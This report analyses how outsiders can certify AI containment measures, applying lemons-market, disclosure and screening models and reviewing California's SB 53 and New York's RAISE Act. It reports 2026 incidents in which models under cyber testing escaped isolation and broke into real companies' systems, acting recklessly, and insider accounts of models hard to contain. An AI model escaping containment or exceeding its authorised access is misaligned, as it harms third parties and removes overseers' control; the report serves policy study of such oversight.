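# Certifying AI containment and safety measures when only the operator knows how good they are

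## What is being certified and what the operator knows

Companies that develop advanced AI systems try to keep them within set limits. They run the systems in test environments without internet access, restrict who may use them, guard the weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), monitor what the systems do and keep procedures for shutting them down. These containment measures also protect people outside the company, including its customers, its insurers and bystanders whose computers an escaped system might break into. Most of these people have little way to judge how good the measures are. One proposed remedy is certification, in which someone outside the company examines the measures and publishes a verdict that others act on.

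In this report, the operator is the company that develops or runs an AI system and maintains its containment measures. An assessor is any outside party that examines those measures, whether called an auditor, evaluator or verifier. A certificate is the assessor's public statement that the measures meet a stated standard. A relying party is anyone who acts on a certificate, such as a customer choosing a supplier, an insurer setting a premium, a court or a regulator. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) similarly defines an audit as an independent examination against established standards, and certification as the formal recognition that often follows.

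The idea of certifying AI predates the current concern about containment. *AI Certification* (Schuett, 2021) summarizes a paper that found seven active or proposed programs in 2020, from a European Commission white paper to a Finnish civics course. According to the paper, certification is useful because it narrows the gap in knowledge between insiders and outsiders, who cannot check such things as a model's bias and explainability. Containment is even harder to judge from outside because the evidence is in a company's internal logs and network settings.

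That gap has two parts. Hidden quality is a fact about the measures that only the operator knows, such as that a monitoring system covers only some of the computers it should. Hidden effort is what the operator does to maintain its measures when no outsider is watching, such as how promptly staff follow up alerts. Economists call the problem caused by hidden quality adverse selection and the problem caused by hidden effort moral hazard. An assessor can hope to discover quality in a single thorough examination, but effort can lapse the week after the assessor leaves.

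### Akerlof's market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account of how hidden quality affects a market, sets out to explain why a car loses so much of its price on leaving the showroom. Some new cars are good and some are bad ("lemons"), and at first nobody knows which. After a while the owner has a fair idea, but buyers still cannot tell, so good and bad used cars sell for the same price. At that price, the owner of a good car would rather keep it, while the owner of a lemon is glad to sell. The cars for sale are therefore worse on average than the cars on the road, and buyers who understand this will pay less.

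A simple model shows that this process can stop all trade. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. At a price *p*, however, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that average car at 3/2 × *p*/2, or three quarters of the price. Their valuation falls short at any price, so nobody buys. Trade would resume if both sides knew equally little about each car, so the damage comes from the unequal knowledge.

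The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared that year, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. Akerlof applied the argument not only to cars but also to medical insurance, which Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying at any price. As the premium rises, the healthiest applicants drop out, the average applicant gets sicker, and the premium has to rise again. Survey figures from 1956 show that 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital cover, compared with 31% of those over 65, which fits this account but cannot prove it.

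The paper's point about incentives matters more for containment than the collapse of trade does. When buyers judge by an average, each good item raises the average a little for every seller, so the reward goes mainly to the group and the seller who paid for the quality gets almost none of it. Akerlof thought that governments or private institutions might recover the lost gains, but warned that such institutions would tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

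### One premium for strong and weak operators

The same argument applies to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious escape of an AI system costs outsiders $500M. Half of all operators are strong, with good containment and a 1% chance of such an escape each year. The other half are weak, with poor containment and a 10% chance. Good containment costs $20M a year more than poor containment, and every operator must insure the full loss. Each operator knows whether it is strong or weak, but insurers do not.

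A fair premium equals the expected loss, leaving out the insurer's costs and profit. For a strong operator that is 1% of $500M, or $5M a year, and for a weak one it is 10%, or $50M. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone the average, $27.5M.

| Per operator, per year | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious escape | 1% | 10% |
| Expected harm to outsiders (the fair premium) | $5M | $50M |
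| Extra cost of containment | $20M | none |
| Total bill at fair premiums | $25M | $50M |
| Total bill at one premium for all | $47.5M | $27.5M |

Strong containment costs an operator $20M a year and prevents $45M of expected harm, a net gain of $25M. With fair premiums, the operator would keep that gain, since its total bill would fall from $50M to $25M. When all operators pay the same premium, a strong operator pays for containment on top of it, so it would save $20M by letting its measures weaken. If all strong operators did so, the average premium would rise to $50M, and every operator would pay twice what it would have paid if all had kept strong containment.

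The prospect of a lower average premium gives an operator little reason to improve unless the pool is very small. In a pool of twenty, one operator that moved from weak to strong would spend $20M and lower the common premium by $45M divided by twenty, or $2.25M. Its nineteen competitors would get the same discount without spending anything. The operator's own saving would exceed its cost only in a pool of two, where it would save $22.5M. Even then, the insurer would have to notice the improvement before it cut the price.

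Waiting for a track record does not help much either. An insurer that initially gives an operator a 50% chance of being strong should raise that estimate to only about 62% after five years without an escape, because escapes are rare enough that even a weak operator has a 59% chance of going that long without one.

Requiring operators to insure changes how the market fails. If insurance were optional, a strong operator that could afford its own losses would refuse to pay $27.5M against an expected loss of $5M. Only weak operators would keep buying, and the premium would rise to $50M, as in medical insurance for the old. Compulsory insurance keeps strong operators in the pool but gives no operator a reason to become or stay strong. A footnote in Akerlof makes the related point that government insurance has an advantage over private insurance in dealing with adverse selection, but not in dealing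 with moral hazard.

A credible certificate would let the insurer charge $5M to some operators and $50M to others. The case for certification in this example depends on whether an assessor can sort operators reliably enough to justify that $45M difference.

### Why customers are a weak corrective

A used-car buyer who cannot judge a car's quality bears the loss if it turns out to be bad, and so has good reason to pay a mechanic for an opinion or look for a better car next time. If an AI escapes containment, however, the harm falls largely on people who never bought anything from the operator. A customer who knew for certain that a supplier's containment was weak might therefore still have little reason to pay more for a rival's.

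In the example, strong containment lowers the expected loss by $45M and costs $20M. Customers who care only about their own losses will pay for it only if they bear at least about 44% of the damage from an escape. Below that share, even perfectly informed customers would choose the cheaper operator with weak containment.

The incidents of 2026 mostly fell well below it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the largest of them did not affect customer data or the operation and availability of the company's products. It damaged another company and OpenAI's own research systems. Customers are sometimes affected, as when OpenAI agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, which Axios reported in September. Business customers do care about some AI risks, and Tomei and colleagues describe uncertainty about those risks as a major barrier to adoption. But these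 buyers hold back because of the danger to their own operations. Tomei and colleagues treat AI risk as a market failure partly because prices leave out harm to third parties, and better information for customers does not by itself put that harm into the price.

A certificate of containment therefore has its effect mainly through the insurers, courts and regulators that rely on it, because they bear the outsiders' losses or can make the operator bear them. The example provides for this by assuming a duty to insure. Where an operator faces neither liability nor a duty to insure, it bears only its own repair costs and the damage to its reputation after an escape, so the certificate has much less effect.

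### The containment incidents of 2026

Most of this was theory until the summer of 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI discovered the connection to its models on July 20 through its own investigation and made it public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

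That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that the search had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. On September 9 Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. The four do not include an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 from its own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model in that incident had internet access by design.

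Meta later confirmed, on August 5, that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Axios, 2026). These disclosures are weaker evidence about containment across the industry than their number suggests, because the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all arose in test environments that a single contractor, Irregular, had built or was running. Irregular traced the Meta and Google incidents to the same fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. OpenAI's models, by contrast, broke through a barrier that was actually in place.

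The cases illustrate how much outsiders depend on what operators choose to disclose. Irregular says it notified all the relevant companies in late July. Google's confirmation came about seven weeks later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had broken the story. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who argue for licensed outside verifiers in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, say the public knows of the OpenAI and Anthropic failures only because the companies disclosed them, and has no independent way to tell excellent safety practices from mediocre ones. The Hugging Face breach is a partial exception, since the victim noticed it unaided, though only OpenAI could fully explain it. In Anthropic's first three cases, the two victims that the company had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing.

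Much more information remains inside the companies. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, many of them not yet public. The count includes failed attempts and episodes from tests in which staff try to provoke misbehavior, and most of the episodes caused no known harm in the real world. An insurer would still want to know how such counts differ between operators, but it has no way to find out.

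*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer think the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that those models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training of new models to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts it.

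Anonymous sources cannot establish how likely an escape is, so an insurer could not use this report to set a premium. But the report does suggest that the quality of containment, unlike the quality of a used car, depends on who or what is inside. Measures that hold one model securely may fail against its successor. An operator with strong containment could therefore end up with weak containment by training a more capable model, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

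### Operators that were wrong about their own measures

The car owner in Akerlof's example knows whether the car is a lemon, but the misconfigured tests of 2026 show that an operator may not know whether its own containment works. Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no internet access, and the company believed this, but the connection was open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until the review in July, about six months after the earliest of the four incidents. If an insurer had asked Anthropic in June whether the test environments were sealed, the company would have honestly but wrongly said yes. A source who spoke to Sabin said that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left each side with its own idea of how the tests would run.

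Information can also exist within a company without reaching the people who need it. An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of disallowed internet access in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of what the models had been doing, and testing resumed after repairs. The intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI researchers said the company did not know about some of the models' activity before the breach. In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI still described its test environment as "highly isolated".

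An operator can misjudge its own incidents even after reviewing them carefully. In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to behave as intended. In September, it withdrew the strong claims behind that judgment. After closer study, it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly, and it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

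So the premise that operators know how good their measures are is only partly true. They know much more than outsiders do and can find out more still; no insurer could have searched 481 million transcripts, for example. But even their better evidence can fall well short of the truth. Suppose, in the example, that one in ten of the operators that sincerely believe themselves strong has an undiscovered fault that makes it weak. The average expected loss for the group is then nine tenths of $5M plus one tenth of $50M, or $9.5M, and an insurer that charged each operator $5M because it trusted their sincere claims would lose money.

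An undiscovered fault also changes the assessor's job. The assessor has to find a weakness that nobody knows about, rather than one the operator knows about and would rather not disclose, and the operator has its own reasons to want it found. An operator that wrongly believes its containment is strong will apply for a certificate in good faith, so a scheme that relies on operators with weak containment not applying will not screen it out. The assessor has to test the measures directly, including the parts that contractors run. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

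## Disclosure by the operator

The simplest way to close the information gap would be for operators to describe their own containment. Strong operators have good reason to do this, while weak ones would rather keep quiet. In the running example, an operator that convinced its insurer that its containment was strong would pay $5M a year instead of $27.5M. Whether disclosure can work without an outside examination depends on what people conclude from an operator's silence and whether they can believe what it publishes.

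### The unraveling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that silence should not protect a seller of poor goods. To apply this to containment, suppose containment has five equally common levels, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). An operator can prove its level at no cost, perhaps by handing over logs that nobody could forge. It may stay silent but cannot lie. Outsiders value each silent operator at the average level of all silent operators.

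If nobody discloses, that average is 3. Operators at levels 5 and 4 do better by proving their quality, so they disclose first. Those still silent average 2, which gives level 3 a reason to disclose. The average then falls to 1.5, and level 2 follows. Only level 1 is left, so outsiders can infer its level from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling. In the running example, it takes one step. Strong operators prove their strength and pay $5M, and the insurer charges everyone else $50M.

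If the argument held in practice, neither certificates nor disclosure laws would be necessary. But it assumes that each operator knows how good its measures are and can prove it, and that outsiders know it can. It also assumes that proof costs nothing to prepare and gives away nothing valuable, and that whatever an operator discloses is true. Outsiders must agree on which measures are better and treat silence as a sign of the worst. The operator must also gain from a higher valuation, which it may not if it bears none of the harm and has no insurer to satisfy. The misconfigured tests of 2026 have already cast doubt on whether operators know how good their measures are, and most of the other assumptions are shaky for containment too.

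### Missing proof and costly proof

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analyzed disclosure when some firms have nothing to disclose and outsiders cannot tell which ones. Suppose half of the operators at each level have no proof, perhaps because they never commissioned a test or hold only records that no outsider would trust. These operators stay silent whatever their level, so an operator with bad news can hide among them.

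Out of 100 operators, fifty have no proof of their level, and their average level is 3. The other fifty have proof, with ten operators at each level from 1 to 5. If the twenty at levels 1 and 2 don't disclose, seventy operators are silent and their average level is 180/70, or about 2.57. An operator at level 3 still gains by disclosing, but one at level 2 does not, so unraveling stops there. Outsiders value every silent operator at about 2.57, so they overvalue those hiding a low level and undervalue an excellent operator that has no proof.

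In Dye's model, having proof is a matter of luck, but with containment it depends partly on how hard the operator looks. Anthropic had incidents to report in July 2026 because it searched its test records. A company that had not searched could have truthfully said that it knew of none. If outsiders are lenient toward operators without evidence, an operator that expects bad results has a reason not to test.

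Disclosure costs also stop unraveling early. If disclosing costs an operator the equivalent of three quarters of a level, operators at levels 5, 4 and 3 still disclose in turn. An operator at level 2 would net only 1.25 by disclosing, compared with 1.5 for silence, so unraveling ends there. In the running example, a strong operator paying the common premium of $27.5M would save $22.5M by proving its strength. It stays silent if the proof would reveal trade secrets worth more than that.

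The effect of costs is less certain when readers find the disclosures hard to interpret. In the model in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), a firm pays to release truthful information, which investors read with random error. The errors help a firm that is barely good enough to disclose, because investors cannot fully separate it from the better firms that disclose too. This makes disclosing more attractive, and if the cost is small enough, every firm may do it. At higher costs, the model usually has two possible outcomes, one with little disclosure and one with a great deal. In the second, disclosure increases as the cost rises. Bertomeu and colleagues offer this as a reason why measures of disclosure costs do not consistently predict how much companies reveal. Safety documents are hard to interpret, so something similar could happen with them.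 However, the model assumes that the released information is genuine and that investors draw the right conclusion when a firm discloses nothing.

### Readers who are too kind to silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that last assumption in the laboratory with a game much like the five-level example. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If both sides reasoned as the unraveling argument requires, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever the number was withheld.

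Senders showed favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld numbers, so senders were right that they would gain by withholding them.

In the five-level example, trusting readers can make silence the better choice for an operator at level 2. Suppose that three in five readers value a silent operator at 3, as if silence meant nothing, while the rest reason correctly. If only operators at levels 1 and 2 stay silent, the skeptical readers value them at 1.5 and the average valuation is 2.4. Disclosing would lower the level 2 operator's valuation from 2.4 to 2.

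The receivers made their mistakes without repeated feedback, so professional insurers, who have much more practice at being suspicious than participants in a laboratory game, might do better. But outsiders rarely learn how good an operator's containment really is, because serious escapes are uncommon even among weak operators. They therefore get little of the feedback that would teach them what to infer when an operator discloses nothing.

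### Redaction and its two explanations

An operator may also have good reasons to withhold information about its containment. A precise account of what triggers a monitoring system helps an attacker avoid triggering it. A list of the network connections left open shows someone trying to steal model weights where to start. Tomei and colleagues describe a trade-off in which secrecy gives the most security but prevents outside scrutiny, while full disclosure helps scrutiny but may expose proprietary technology.

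A gap in a published report may therefore mean that the operator is protecting a good system or hiding a bad one, and readers can't tell which from the gap alone. Suppose, in the running example, that half of the strong operators redact the section on monitoring for sound reasons, and that every weak operator redacts it too. Of 100 operators, 75 then publish a report with a gap, and 25 of those are strong. The fair premium for the group is $35M, so each strong operator in it pays $30M too much and each weak one pays $15M too little.

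An insurer could instead treat every gap as proof of weakness and charge $50M. Unraveling depends on this skepticism, but here it would do harm, because strong operators would save $45M a year by publishing details they ought to keep secret, and some probably would.

Operators can give information about results they leave out of a report without disclosing them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting tests of AI systems, asks developers which legal or strategic limits kept results out of the report, how they deal with the risk that unfavorable tests go unreported, whether they left out results from tests of earlier versions of a model, and whether they used a cryptographic commitment. To make such a commitment, an operator publishes a short code computed from a confidential file. If the operator later shows the file to an assessor, the assessor can recompute the code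 to confirm that nobody has altered the file since the code was published, but this does not show that its contents were true.

### What California and New York make operators publish

Two states have written disclosure duties into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53; text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500M in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

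The framework must cover ten subjects. Several concern containment directly: the security of unreleased model weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risks from models that the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also describe its approach to third-party assessment of its safeguards, although the law does not require it to hire assessors. A developer that materially changes its framework has thirty days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

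When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. A large developer's report summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The report can be part of a system card or model card, which developers already use to describe a new model and its tests.

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they have removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But developers judge for themselves whether a redaction is necessary, and the law sets up no routine review of their redactions.

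The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, this extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1M per violation. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments to the bill added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10M.

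New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an agreed amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley. As amended, the act copies most of SB 53's publication duties, including the ten subjects, the grounds for redaction and the rule on false statements. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits the third-party audit found in earlier drafts. Most of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter than SB 53.

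| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Required content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Maximum penalty | $1M per violation | $1M for the first violation, $3M for each later one |
| Registration | None | Statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
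| Power to add publication duties | None | A state office may add them by regulation |

New York has begun preparing for enforcement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026. The state office has also opened registration.

Both laws leave out much of what an insurer would want to know about containment. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The $500M escape in the running example would fall below that threshold unless it also hurt many people. Transparency reports are due only when a developer deploys a model, and giving a model to an outside firm mainly for testing does not count as deployment, but the known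 escapes of 2026 happened during tests. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, but they send the summaries to a state office, and both laws exempt the summaries from public records requests. California's bill would have made such assessments public until a late amendment removed that requirement.

The summer's incidents showed how narrow California's SB 53 is. The law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and Scott Wiener, who wrote it, regards that gap as a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

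### How complete the published documents have been

Disclosure was voluntary before these laws, so the record of that period is a rough test of the unraveling argument. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that at least twelve companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year. But the frameworks differed in scope and detail, and many did not explicitly link a model's capabilities to the real-world harm they could do. The update also cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on the security of model weights, which is the measure closest to containment.

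California's legislators also found, in the opening section of SB 53, that the major developers already published frameworks as good practice, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the twelve published frameworks against set criteria, and assumes that they will inevitably have shortcomings while standards for managing AI risk are so new.

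Documents about individual models have similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% described the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it required. Only about 65% included a safety evaluation, often a superficial one. If readers reliably penalized omissions, few developers would leave out the safety evaluation. But the sample is poor evidence about frontier operators because it covers models of many types and sizes. Some of the developers may have had no safety evaluation to report, like Dye's firms without proof, rather than a bad result to hide.

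A better example of how hard these documents are to use came in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the company's own framework required, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Because SB 53 makes frameworks binding, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

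OpenAI denied the allegation. The company said its framework requires the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods), and that this model had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

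Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the published documents, even though OpenAI disclosed a good deal. The company wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. SB 53 also penalizes a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum standard for what the framework must promise, so developers can reduce their legal risk by making vague promises. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". New York's demand for detail encourages more precise promises, but how strongly will depend on the office that enforces it.

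### What a legal duty adds

A duty to publish solves some of the problems of voluntary disclosure. A large developer must now say whether it has a framework, so readers need not guess what its silence means. The common list of subjects makes gaps easier to spot and companies easier to compare. Commitments that a company could once drop without consequence now bind it until it publishes a change. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

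Critics reply that a framework describes what a company plans to do. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions" where catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is more favorable and describes the law as trusting companies to disclose while empowering government to verify what they disclose, but it too says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The text of SB 53 supports the critics on this point, since it creates no program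 of inspections or audits.

Whistleblowers are the most promising of these checks because they can see from the inside how good the measures are. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation. Another late amendment removed contractors from that protection, although several of the 2026 incidents arose in a contractor's test environments. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

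The penalties are also small compared with what an operator could gain from a convincing lie. In the running example, a weak operator that passed itself off as strong would cut its premium by $45M a year. A $1M fine would take back about 2% of that, and even the original $10M would have left the operator with most of the gain. A company that repeated the lie could face several penalties, and it would also risk a fraud claim or the loss of its insurance cover. But all of these consequences depend on someone discovering that the statement was false.

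Heavier fines would not help with honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's belief that its test environments were sealed. If the company had published that belief, the statement would have been false but still lawful, provided a court found the belief reasonable. An insurer could have learned the truth only from someone who tested whether the environments could connect to the outside.

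## Designing a test that weak operators avoid

An insurer that cannot rely on an operator's account of its containment can ask an assessor to test it. But tests are sometimes wrong, so an operator with weak containment may apply hoping to pass by luck. How much the insurer can conclude from a certificate therefore depends on both the test's accuracy and which operators apply. A good scheme makes applying worthwhile only for operators with strong containment.

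### Signaling and screening

The idea comes from the labor market. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education even if education doesn't make people more productive. Suppose some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units and 1 to everyone else. The more productive applicants get 1.2 units because doing so costs them 0.6 and raises their pay by 1, while the less productive ones don't because it would cost them 1.2. Employers then find that educated applicants are more productive, so they keep paying them more.

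Education works as a signal here only because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. Spence also showed that signaling can be wasteful. Employers could also settle on a threshold of 1.9 units, which would sort applicants no better and cost the productive ones more. In another stable outcome, everyone gets the same education because employers assume that anyone without it is less productive, and employers again learn nothing. Similarly, a certificate that every operator holds could fail to show whose safety measures are better.

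In signaling, the side that knows more acts to prove its quality, while in screening, the side that knows less sets terms that lead others to sort themselves. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of insurers offering a choice between a lower premium and a lower deductible. Certification has elements of both, since an insurer or regulator sets the test and operators reveal something about their quality by deciding to take it. Strong and weak operators may pay the same fee for each attempt, but weak ones fail more often. If an attempt costs $10M, a strong operator that passes 90% of the time pays about $11M per certificate on average, while a weak one that passes 10% of the time pays $100M.

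### What applying should cost

In the running example, a certificate that cuts the premium from $50M to $5M is worth $45M a year. The cost of applying includes the assessor's fee, staff time and the work of preparing systems for the test.

| Per operator, per year | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 90% | 10% |
| Average saving on the premium | $40.5M | $4.5M |
| Extra cost of containment | $20M | none |
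| Highest application cost worth paying | $20.5M | $4.5M |

Any application cost between $4.5M and $20.5M deters weak operators from applying and still rewards an operator for investing in strong containment. If applying costs $10M, a strong operator pays an average of $39.5M a year for containment, the application and its premium. A weak operator pays $50M if it does not apply and an average of $55.5M if it does.

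One in ten strong operators fails the test and pays the full $50M. An insurer that allowed for this would charge operators without certificates their true average, about $45.9M. The certificate would then be worth a little less, and the workable range would narrow to $4.1M to $16.8M.

An assessor could deter weak operators without imposing the full cost on strong ones by requiring a deposit and returning it to operators that pass. A deposit just above $5M would deter a weak operator, which would lose it nine times out of ten, but would cost a strong operator about $0.5M on average. Forfeited deposits should go to someone other than the assessor, who would otherwise profit from failing applicants.

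A flat cost also deters small operators more than large ones. An operator whose AI could do only a tenth as much damage would save at most $4.5M with a certificate, so a $5M application cost would keep it out however good its containment was.

### The rule from drug trials

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) derives a general rule from a similar problem in medicine. A drug company often has a good idea whether its drug works, while the regulator sees only the results of a trial. Suppose a trial costs $10M and an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100M, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to make $5M before costs, so it will not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it can expect to make $50M before costs, so it will. With twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs passing 80% of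 the time, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the trial is as accurate as before.

To deter weak operators from applying, a test's false-pass rate must be no higher than the cost of applying divided by the value of the certificate. A containment certificate that costs $2M to apply for and saves $45M needs a false-pass rate below 4.4%. If a law required the same certificate to release a model worth $1 billion, the rate would have to be below 0.2%, so a test that is good enough to set a premium may be far too weak for licensing.

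Bates and colleagues applied the rule to simplified versions of US drug approval, assuming that trials cost $50M in total. If approval requires two successful trials, a placebo passes 0.0625% of the time. That is strict enough to make testing a placebo unprofitable when the drug would earn $10 billion, but not when it would earn $100 billion. If one success in two trials were enough, a company could expect a profit of $444M from testing a placebo in a $10 billion market. The regulator is usually stricter, though they note that it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant and one insignificant trial.

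The rule also protects a regulator that does not know how many weak applicants exist. Bates and colleagues proved that schemes that satisfy it give the best worst-case result, because any scheme that makes bluffing profitable does badly when most potential applicants are bluffers. But when applying costs little and the prize is large, the test has to be so strict that it may also fail many strong operators.

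The model assumes that applicants know their own quality, so the fee doesn't deter operators who are unaware of their faults. Only an accurate test can screen them out. If 100 operators apply believing they are strong and ten are wrong, 81 of the 90 strong operators and one of the ten faulty ones pass. The average expected loss is about $5.5M for the certified operators, compared with $9.5M for all 100.

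### Retries

Free retries can ruin a scheme that would otherwise work. If one application covers five independent attempts, a weak operator passes at least once 41% of the time, and the cost needed to deter it rises from $4.5M to about $18.4M. A sixth attempt raises that cost to $21.1M.

With eight attempts, a higher fee no longer helps. A weak operator has a 57% chance of passing and saves $25.6M on average. A strong operator is almost certain to pass and saves $45M. The $19.4M difference is less than the $20M cost of strong containment, so an operator does better to stay weak and keep trying. In general, the certificate makes it worth investing in strong containment only if doing so raises the chance of passing by at least 44 percentage points.

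Charging the full cost for every attempt solves the problem, but there are good reasons to let an operator try again, especially after repairing a fault. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) extended the rule to tests that an applicant can continue for as long as it likes under a single fee. The extended rule counts all the evidence from earlier attempts, including failures.

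In the running example, an assessor could keep a score for each operator, starting at 1. It would multiply the score by nine after each pass, because strong operators pass nine times as often as weak ones, and divide it by nine after each failure. An operator earns the certificate when its score reaches 9. Passing the first attempt is enough, but an operator that fails it needs two more passes than failures from then on. A strong operator eventually reaches 9, but a weak one has only a one-in-nine chance of ever doing so, so any fee above $5M deters it.

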